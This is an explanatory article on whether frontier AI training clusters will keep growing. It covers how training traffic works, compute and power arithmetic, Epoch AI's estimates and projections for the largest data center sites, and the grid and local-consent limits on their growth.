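# Will Frontier AI Training Clusters Keep Growing, and What Would Distributed Training Change?

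## What is a training cluster, and why are its chips kept together?

A training cluster is a set of computer chips that work together to produce one artificial intelligence model. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, which do large numbers of multiplications at once, and the largest clusters hold more than a hundred thousand of them. The chips produce a long list of numbers, called the model's parameters. A leading language model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters. A training run is the continuous computation that sets those numbers, from the first update to the last.

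Clusters and the data centers that house them have grown over successive generations of models. By November 2026 the largest single site, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about one gigawatt to its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks AI hardware, partly through satellite images and building permits.) Companies put so many chips in one place because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and distance slows the exchange. Distance slows some of these exchanges far less than others, which makes training across several sites conceivable.

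### One training step

A language model learns by predicting text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training then repeats a cycle, called the training step, many thousands of times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, divides the step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the software calculates the gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would alter the prediction error. A chip's memory holds only a little text at a time, so the third phase adds up the gradients from many portions of text. In the last phase, the update, an optimization algorithm shifts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error.

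A batch is all the text used in one training step. It usually contains one million to ten million tokens. Dante's *Divine Comedy* is about 125,000 tokens long, and one batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was about 26 times that length.

No single chip could train a large model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes before training starts, and training needs roughly four to ten times that much memory. NVIDIA's H100, the field's standard of comparison, has 80 gigabytes. Even with enough memory, one chip would take years to do the arithmetic.

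So the chips share the batch. Each group of chips computes a gradient from its own portion of the text, and then all the groups combine their gradients into one. The name for this operation is all-reduce: every participant starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the combined list. The crude way is for each participant to send its full list to all the others, and the traffic soon becomes enormous. In the more economical ring all-reduce, each participant cuts its list into pieces and passes them to a neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes them on. A second trip around the ring delivers the finished totals to everyone. With *p* participants and a gradient of size *M*, each one sends

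2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

which stays just under 2*M* however many take part. The number of rounds is 2(*p* − 1), however, and every round adds a fixed delay. Arranging the participants as a tree cuts the rounds to about 2 log₂ *p*, which suits small messages, though links near the root can clog when the messages are large. An all-reduce therefore needs both bandwidth (how much data a link carries per second) and low latency (how soon the data starts to arrive). More fiber can buy the first over a long distance. It cannot do much about the second.

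In synchronous training, the usual method, every chip waits for the combined gradient before it takes the next step. This keeps all copies of the model identical, but the slowest chip determines how long each step takes. A coherent cluster is a training cluster whose chips are close enough together, and connected by a fast enough network, to combine their gradients at every step.

### Three ways to divide the work

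Data parallelism is the simplest way to split training across chips. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the batch. The groups communicate only once per step, to combine gradients, but the message is as large as the model. At two bytes per value, the gradient of a 405-billion-parameter model is about 810 gigabytes, and the chips in each group divide the transfer among themselves. Much of it can happen during the backward pass.

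Data parallelism has a ceiling, because more copies need either a larger batch or a smaller share of it each. The critical batch size is the amount of data per step beyond which adding more gives sharply diminishing returns. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained a series of models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that this threshold rises mainly with the amount of training data, not with the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) turns their measurements into a working rule, with *D* for the total number of training tokens:

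critical batch size ≈ 22.9 × *D*^0.47 tokens

So ten times the data supports a batch only about three times as large. The rule comes from experiments on small models that used far less data than frontier runs do, so the trend is more reliable than the exact number.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself. A language model is a stack of layers, and each chip, or group of chips, holds a few consecutive ones. The first group processes some text and sends its intermediate results to the second, and so on to the top of the stack. The backward pass then returns along the same route. Groups communicate many times per step, once for each portion of text they pass along, but only with their neighbors. The messages are moderate in size (about 50 megabytes each way in Avesani and colleagues' small example). The weakness is that a group sits idle while it waits for work from the one before it.

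Tensor parallelism goes further and splits the arithmetic inside each layer. Each chip sharing a layer computes part of the result, and none can continue until they have combined the parts in an operation called an all-reduce. A standard version needs four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, that means one every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and one every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. The chips can do little other work while they wait, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a single server, where the links are fastest.

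Many recent models add a fourth kind of traffic. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that for one such model, DeepSeek-V3, this traffic takes up around 20% of training time before optimization when all the experts sit within one group of fast-linked chips, and 40–60% when it has to cross between ordinary servers.

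Large runs combine these methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a 405-billion-parameter model, describes a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Eight chips in one server shared each layer, sixteen such servers in a pipeline made up one copy of the model, and 128 copies divided the batch (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). Meta chose this arrangement so that the method that needs the most communication would use the shortest wires.

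### What distance costs

That run used chips from a single building, which housed a network of about 24,000 GPUs. Meta's later clusters have outgrown single buildings, and communication takes longer over greater distances. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, compared with two GPUs in the same rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between neighboring buildings. Extra switches and longer cables cause most of the added delay. Bandwidth is also scarcer, since the links between zones and between buildings cannot carry everything the chips could send at once.

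*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training cluster that spans several nearby buildings. Each copy of the model runs on thousands of GPUs inside one building, and only the gradients, the traffic that best tolerates delay, travel between buildings. A step takes about 20 seconds, so the buildings exchange gradients about three times a minute, while tensor parallelism can need hundreds of exchanges a second. Keeping chips together therefore already means keeping them on one campus rather than in one building. Whether they could be spread across cities is a separate question.

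Communication slows training even inside one data center. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on growing numbers of H100s, keeping the amount of work per chip the same. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, each chip's output fell by 37% because the chips spent more of their time waiting for data. Power draw per chip fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, because a waiting chip uses nearly as much electricity as a busy one. The size of the slowdown depends on how the work is divided among the chips. This experiment used only a form of data parallelism, and adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 chips raised output by about half. But engineers have to find the right arrangement again for each new cluster size.

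### How much computing a run takes

The total arithmetic in a training run, its training compute, is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak performance per chip × utilization × time

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve on the model's own arithmetic. It is typically 30–50% for large runs, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it compiles its figures.

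Llama 3 makes a convenient example in round numbers. Take 16,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, at 40% utilization, for 6 million seconds:

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6,000,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which matches the training budget that Meta published. The 6 million seconds, about 70 days without a stop, are an inference from the other figures.

Half as many chips could do the same work in twice the time, so training compute and cluster size can grow at different rates. Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier models after 2018 rose about 4.2-fold a year, while the number of chips rose 1.7-fold. Faster chips (1.4-fold a year) and longer runs (1.5-fold) accounted for most of the rest.

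H100-equivalents allow the computing capacity of different chips to be compared. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit performance of one H100, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. (The Llama 3 example has about half that because Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles at half the speed.) A newer chip with a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, so a million H100-equivalents scattered over fifty towns count the same as a million in one coherent cluster, although only the single cluster could run ordinary synchronous training at full speed.

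### Power and energy

Power figures for data centers come in layers, and news reports often leave out which layer they mean. IT power is the electrical capacity of a site's computing hardware: the chips, the rest of each server, and the network. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio between the two is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

facility power = IT power × PUE

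Here is how the layers build up for the H100, using the overheads that Epoch AI applies in its own estimates.

| Layer | Per H100 | 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 0.70 kW | 11 MW |
| Chip with its share of the server | 1.28 kW | 20 MW |
| All computing hardware (IT power) | 1.45 kW | 23 MW |
| Whole facility, at a PUE of 1.2 | 1.74 kW | 28 MW |

Only 40% of the total power reaches the chips. Ostrovsky (2026) likewise writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the chips take less than half of an AI data center's power.

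PUE has two versions. Peak PUE compares capacities, and Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. Ordinary PUE compares energy use over a period, and tends to be a little lower because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. The choice of layer matters because, at a PUE of 1.3, a site with one gigawatt of facility power has about 770 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power figures for sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

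These figures are all capacities, meaning the most power a site can draw. Actual draw is lower because some equipment is idle or down for maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that it averages 60–80% of capacity.

Power, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the rate at which a site uses electricity, while energy, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the total it uses over time. A one-gigawatt site, which draws enough power for around a million American homes, would use 8.8 TWh in a year at full capacity, or about 5 to 7 TWh at 60–80% of capacity. In the Llama 3 example, 28 megawatts for 70 days comes to at most 0.05 TWh. The grid connection limits a site's power, while its fuel use and emissions depend on its energy use. A change in how companies train models could affect power without affecting energy use, or the reverse.

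### Site, cluster and total compute

A site is one data center building or campus. In Epoch AI's database, a site's buildings are usually within 10 kilometers of each other and might not share a network. A site can hold one training cluster, several, or none, so its size is only an upper limit on the size of any training cluster inside it. Site rankings also depend on the unit of measurement. New Carlisle has the most IT power, but Colossus 2 in Memphis has more H100-equivalents.

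Besides doing training runs, sites devote much of their work to experiments and to inference, which means using finished models to answer users' requests. Ostrovsky reports that at three developers, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

A company's total compute is larger still, because it covers every site the company owns or rents. No single site comes close to the world total. In late 2025, the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) together held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW of power.

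The size of a site, the size of a training cluster and a company's total compute could each peak while the other two grow. If the local grid can't supply more power, a site stops growing, but its owner can still enlarge a training cluster by linking the site to a second one. A company might keep its training clusters at one size while expanding the same campus to serve more users. It could also build dozens of medium-sized sites, which would multiply its total compute without setting a record for the largest site or cluster. And a training cluster can grow inside a site that adds no chips, if the company reassigns chips from users and experiments to training for a few months.

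## How fast have the largest clusters grown, and how much power do they use?

Companies rarely disclose how many chips a training run used, so the best long record of growth covers sites rather than clusters. In January 2019 the AI supercomputer with the largest power capacity was Summit, a 13-megawatt machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By 2025 it was Colossus, a 280-megawatt machine that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built in Memphis, according to Epoch AI. Capacity rose 20-fold in about six years, doubling roughly every year and a half, and growth has since sped up.

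### The record since August 2024

Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown 3.3-fold a year since Colossus opened in August 2024. The table lists some of the record holders from that analysis, followed by two later figures for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second Memphis campus.

| Date | Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
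| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

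To get the growth rate, Epoch AI took the largest site at each date, which left ten past observations, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of capacity over time. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant rate of growth, and the rate converts directly into a doubling time:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln 3.3 ≈ 7 months

The fit uses only ten points, and they come from fewer than ten sites because New Carlisle and Colossus 1 each set the record more than once as they expanded. The analysis also begins almost two years after the release of ChatGPT, when spending from the AI boom was starting to produce finished buildings. The 3.3-fold growth rate therefore describes a construction boom, and the fit doesn't show how long such a boom can last.

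The individual data points are also uncertain. For a record holder, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to fall within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, and the true opening date within three months. For other sites it allows a factor of 1.5 and six months. To test how these errors affect the growth rate, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations, each time shifting the data at random by errors of about this size, identifying the record holders again and fitting a new line. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, or from a doubling every ten months to one every five. Over two years, that means an increase of between 5-fold and 26-fold. Epoch AI calls the range illustrative and does not treat it as a true confidence interval.

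One of the points already looks doubtful. The June analysis listed Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, as the record holder in May 2026, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a running log of changes to the dataset, shows Prometheus rising from 536,000 to 770,000 only on November 30. If the newer figure is right, Prometheus did not hold the record in May. Removing that point would hardly change the slope, because New Carlisle was at about 690,000 by then.

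A site missing from the data would be a bigger problem. The dataset covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, and about 44% by September. Incomplete coverage matters less for a record of the largest site, because the researchers looked for the biggest ones first. But they focused on the United States and acknowledge that they may have missed a large facility abroad.

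Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dividing the growth rate of computing capacity by that of power (3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.4) suggests that the record sites get about 40% more computing from each megawatt every year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. A site can therefore gain computing capacity without a larger grid connection when its owner replaces the chips.

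### What the estimates rest on

Few operators publish a full count of their chips. When Epoch AI knows the type and number of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip. Otherwise, it estimates power from the cooling equipment, which is less reliable. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves as heat, so the number and size of the chillers and fans visible in satellite images limit how much hardware can run inside. Epoch AI also uses permits and company statements to help date each stage.

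Colossus 2 offers a rough check on the cooling method. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that images showed 121 chillers there in September 2025, enough to support about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing later described the first cluster at the site as having about 110,000 processors and some 210 megawatts of computing power.

Other figures need more guesswork. Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, at Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where it runs chips for OpenAI. It gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts all eight from November 1, for a total of 824 megawatts. That date is an estimate based on how Building 8 looked in March, which was roughly how Building 3 had looked seven months before it opened. A quarter of the 824 megawatts therefore depends on the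 assumption that work on Building 8 continued at the same pace as on Building 3.

Amazon cools its New Carlisle data center with outside air, so there are no big chillers to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates several of the buildings using the rule of thumb that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished. By this rule, seven buildings were operating by October 2025. The estimate has some outside support, because the head of Amazon's cloud business said that month that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, about what seven buildings would hold.

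### Which site is the largest?

On November 27, 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of Colossus 2's IT power from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, after increasing its count of NVIDIA B300 chips there from 330,000 to about 475,000. Colossus 2 replaced New Carlisle as the cluster with the most IT power in the Epoch AI database, where it already had the most computing capacity. The last column of the table divides computing capacity by IT power.

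| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle differs from the other four sites in running Trainium2, a chip Amazon designed. It gets about a third less computing from each megawatt than they do, so it ranks second in power but third in capacity. It still gets slightly more computing per megawatt than a site full of H100s would. At 1.45 kilowatts of IT power per H100, one megawatt supports about 690 of them.

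The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by 20% in IT power, but it moved ahead only after a 32% revision. About one in five IT power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so New Carlisle could still use more. Colossus 2's lead in computing capacity, about 45% over Abilene, is more certain.

As of early December 2026, the 99 sites in the database have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overhead raise that to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Colossus 2 accounts for about 8% of the total.

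### What happened to last year's projections

In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably each pass one gigawatt of facility power during 2026, and gave a month for each. To allow comparison, the table below converts each site's current IT power to facility power, multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one. The last column gives the first date when a site's converted power was about a gigawatt or more.

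| Site | Projected to pass 1 GW | Facility power, early December 2026 | Passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.2–1.5 GW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.5–1.7 GW | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 0.8–0.9 GW | Not yet |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8–0.9 GW | Not yet |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1.0–1.2 GW | November 2026 |

Abilene is close to 1 gigawatt. At a PUE of 1.2 it would fall just short, but a higher ratio is more plausible for Texas. For another Stargate campus 20 kilometers away, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* converts 1.4 gigawatts of IT power into about 2 gigawatts of facility power, because the summers are hot and closed-loop cooling uses more electricity. A similar ratio would put Abilene at almost 1.2 gigawatts if the last two buildings are running.

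All five sites missed their expected month. Three were two to four months late, Prometheus is at least half a year late, and Fairwater Atlanta may be smaller than expected, since Epoch AI had called it a borderline case from the start. Epoch AI's method makes some lateness likely, because it dates a milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it. Delays of this length slow the trend but don't end it. When the record doubles every ten months, a four-month delay leaves it about a quarter lower than planned at any given moment.

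SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 took about 15 and a half months from the first land clearing to reach a gigawatt. That was longer than the 12 months the company had planned, but less than the roughly 25 months New Carlisle needed and the 29 Abilene needed. The forecast of computing capacity was more accurate than the schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's latest estimate is 1.475 million.

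Projections for sites due later have changed in both size and date. In *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, but warned that this estimate was more speculative than most. That is equivalent to around 2.5 to 2.75 gigawatts of IT power, the measure used in the current projection of 2.263 gigawatts in May 2028. Projected IT power has therefore fallen by between a tenth and a fifth, and the date has slipped by about eight months. The change of measure accounts for more than half of the difference between the two published figures.

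### The sites due by 2028

Five campuses could take the record from Colossus 2 or come close to it, if they open as planned.

| Site | Chip owner | Projected IT power | Projected H100-equivalents | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Possibly Meta | 1,133 MW | 2.3 million | November 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | March 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million | May 2028 |
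| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | December 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 2,064 MW | 5.2 million | December 2029 |

Newer chips provide more computing capacity for the same power. In the table, New Carlisle would use more electricity than Stargate New Mexico but have about a third of its computing capacity. Any forecast of capacity for 2028 therefore depends on assumptions about chips that have not yet been installed.

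The dates depend on different kinds of evidence. At New Carlisle, some foundations were visible by May 2026, and the projection adds the 22 months that earlier buildings took from that stage. In Wisconsin, Microsoft had replaced its original design with one that has more buildings. Workers were still grading the land, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* assumes an average build time of two years from there. Only one building, using 369 megawatts, was running there by summer 2026, and a second should double that in February 2027. In New Mexico, no building had a finished roof in June. A stormwater permit gives the end of 2027 as the completion date, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year as a precaution.

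At Hyperion, by contrast, the buildings are ahead of the power supply. Satellite images from September 2026 show three buildings complete and most of the others well advanced. Yet Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects no computing capacity before the end of 2028, when the local utility plans to have two gas plants ready. The first stage would then bring 1,117 megawatts and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In June 2026, the projection had been 3.7 million H100-equivalents for January 2028.

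That revision changes the outlook for the record. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would bring the record back to the trend. Hyperion is now expected a year later than it was then. Cedar Rapids has kept its date, but Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* now projects 2.3 million H100-equivalents there instead of 3.5 million. That would barely exceed the 2.1 million projected for Colossus 2, which is adding a third building. On these figures, the next big jump would come from Wisconsin in May 2028, but its capacity would be only a little over half of what the fitted line gives for that month.

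SpaceXAI may expand faster than these projections. In September, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that the company planned to add 660,000 GPUs in 2026, for a total of nearly 1.44 million in operation, and was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them. These are company-wide totals, so they do not translate directly into a figure for Colossus 2.

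Longer-range plans are much bigger. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant in Ohio (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The 10 gigawatts cited in news coverage refer to new energy infrastructure, so the IT power would be lower, perhaps 7.7 gigawatts at a PUE of 1.3. The first 800 megawatts of computing capacity should arrive in 2028, which would make the campus about as large as Abilene is today, and construction will continue through 2032. NVIDIA has guaranteed the first 4.25 gigawatts of data center capacity. The lease is good evidence that OpenAI and its backers expect to want a site several times larger than any now running, but weaker evidence that they will need one for a single training run, since the campus could just as well serve users.

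The size of China's largest sites is less certain. In July 2026 the developer Z.ai finished building a "1GW-class" data center that uses only Chinese-made chips and was already partly operating, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). It is unclear from the announcement whether the gigawatt is IT or facility power, and how much of it was running. A gigawatt of Chinese chips would also do less computing than a gigawatt of American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt, which is 40% of the figure for Colossus 2. If Z.ai's chips perform similarly, a full gigawatt of IT power would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, roughly equal to the American record at the end of 2025.

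### The largest site and the largest known training run

The largest known training run as of August 2026 drew just over 100 megawatts, about 20 times the power GPT-3 needed in 2020. This figure comes from Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's database of models to track the highest value published so far. The IT power of Colossus 2 is 12 times that of the training run, but the site figure is a maximum and the training figure is an average. At 60–80% of its capacity, the site would draw 0.9 to 1.4 gigawatts including overhead, still roughly ten times as much as the training run.

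Part of the gap probably comes from missing data. The power estimates cover fewer models than the training compute estimates, and Poleg notes that the record may change as the database adds more. Timing also explains some of the gap, because a model released in the summer of 2026 trained on hardware from some months earlier, when the largest sites were smaller.

In November 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of training runs and estimated that the largest could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 100 megawatts supports about 120,000. To meet the forecast, training runs would have to grow about 20-fold by the end of 2027, unless some developer has already completed a run far larger than the known record. A run of the forecast size would need slightly more capacity than Cedar Rapids, the largest site projected to open before 2028.

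The rest of the gap comes from how companies use their sites. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, which owns the chips; Anthropic, a rival developer, which planned to start using the site in June 2026; and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. How they divide the chips is not public, but capacity that one company is using is not available for another's training run. SpaceXAI also did not build the site as one machine. SpaceX's filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 processors and a second of the same size, with 210 and 220 megawatts of computing power respectively, followed by an expansion of at least 220,000 processors. A training run that used the whole first cluster would have set a record for power, but would have used less than a fifth of what the site can now supply.

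## What could stop a single site from growing?

The largest campus due in 2028 would use nearly twice as much power as the largest one today. An even larger site would need more electricity, the consent of people nearby, and a great deal of money and equipment. Moving data also limits growth, even at a site with unlimited power, because chips spend more of their time on it as more of them share a training run.

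### Connecting to the grid

A company that wants grid power for a new site applies to the grid operator, whose engineers study whether existing power plants and lines can supply the site and what upgrades it would need. The application waits behind many others, including those from new power plants. Requests above 200 megawatts take the longest to process, at more than 55 months, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025). All the leading American sites are well above that size. In many other places the wait can be five to ten years, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

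The table compares the waits for power with the time that Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Stargate Abilene took to reach one gigawatt.

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Campus, from land clearing to 1 GW | 15–29 months |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| US grid connection above 200 MW | over 4.5 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| New power plant above 3 GW | about 5 years |
| Grid connection in many jurisdictions | up to 5–10 years |

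Buildings can therefore be ready years before their electricity, as at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

The queues also contain many projects that nobody will build. In Texas, large users had requested 63 gigawatts by December 2024, about three-quarters of it for data centers. By January 2026, requests had passed 230 gigawatts, although the state's record demand is 85. The IEA warns that only a limited and uncertain share of such requests will turn into real demand. Many grid operators now want larger deposits and firmer schedules, and some connect whichever project is ready first. The queue exaggerates the shortage of power, but serious projects still have to wait behind speculative requests until operators clear them out.

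Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centers, are stuck in grid connection queues. Up to 1,600 gigawatts of that could connect fairly soon if operators used existing grids better, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Part of the gain would come from more flexible connections, for example for users who agree to draw less power at busy times.

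The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, still treats the grid as a bottleneck. It counts 93 large AI data centers with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, as Morales reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). They average about 540 megawatts each, so campuses of several gigawatts remain exceptions. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, according to a news article on the same report, Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

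### How much power one place can receive

The quickest source of power is an existing plant that seldom runs. Epoch AI searched for American gas plants with spare capacity, and the best it found was Rock Springs in Maryland, which generates only 2% of what it could in a year and has about 800 megawatts available. A site that needs much more power than that would have to draw on several plants or on new ones.

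Most of that power has to arrive over transmission lines, and the largest American lines run at 765 kilovolts. A corridor with two such circuits carries 6 to 7 gigawatts over a long distance. It could easily supply a two-gigawatt campus, but a ten-gigawatt campus would need a second corridor or its own power plants. Texas is only now getting its first 765-kilovolt lines. Oncor, the utility building some of them, writes in *765 kv transmission* that one 765-kilovolt line delivers as much power as three double-circuit lines at 345 kilovolts. China, India and the European Union have high-voltage direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 gigawatts.

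Getting land and approval along the whole length of a new power line is a bigger obstacle than the cost. One line proposed in Texas, 214 to 244 miles long, would cost $1.6–1.9 billion, plus nearly $400 million for work at a switching station, according to Transformer Technology's *The Billion-Dollar Build for the Massive 765-kV Texas Power Line Announced* (2026). A gigawatt of data center costs about 20 times as much.

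A whole region can also run short of generation. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states, uses auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available in a given year. Its auction for 2028–29 fell 6.8 gigawatts short of its reliability requirement, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026). The shortfall is about four times the facility power of Colossus 2. Moving a project elsewhere within PJM's territory does not avoid the shortage.

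Utilities have reasons to prefer smaller customers. If a utility builds plants and lines for a five-gigawatt campus and the tenant goes bankrupt, it may not find another nearby customer for that much electricity. Several smaller sites in different places carry less risk. Large sites also strain the grid because their demand changes so fast. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes repeated swings in server load of more than half of rated capacity within a second, or over 500 megawatts at a one-gigawatt site. Batteries can absorb the swings, and the IEA thinks data centers could have 20–25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

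In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would likely be possible by 2030. It thought a single local grid was unlikely to supply more than 10 gigawatts, which is close to the projected demand of all the data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest concentration in the country. The estimate has held up so far. The biggest campus projected for 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin, would need 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts including overhead, and OpenAI's Ohio campus would not be complete until 2032.

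### Generating power on site

Companies often avoid the queue by burning natural gas at the site. The first Colossus started this way. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no AI data center with plans for more than one gigawatt of off-grid power, but SpaceXAI has since begun building a 1.2-gigawatt plant.

A site without a grid connection needs more generating capacity than it uses, because its demand varies and it has no backup from the grid when a turbine fails. The IEA calculates that reliable supply takes generating capacity 30–70% above the site's demand, so a campus with two gigawatts of facility power would need 2.6 to 3.4 gigawatts of generators. It would also need a large gas pipeline, which limits where it can be built.

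Turbines also take a long time to arrive. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and a company that orders one now may wait about as long for it as for a grid connection. Companies have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity at data centers, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction, nearly all of it in the United States, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the IEA's research. The wait for turbines helps explain this gap. The IEA expects about 15–27 gigawatts to be running by 2030, which is enough for several very large campuses, but most developers still want a grid connection eventually.

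### Local consent

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data center in their area. The Pew Research Center found in July and August that 54% considered data centers mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. AIAIAI.FYI cites both polls.

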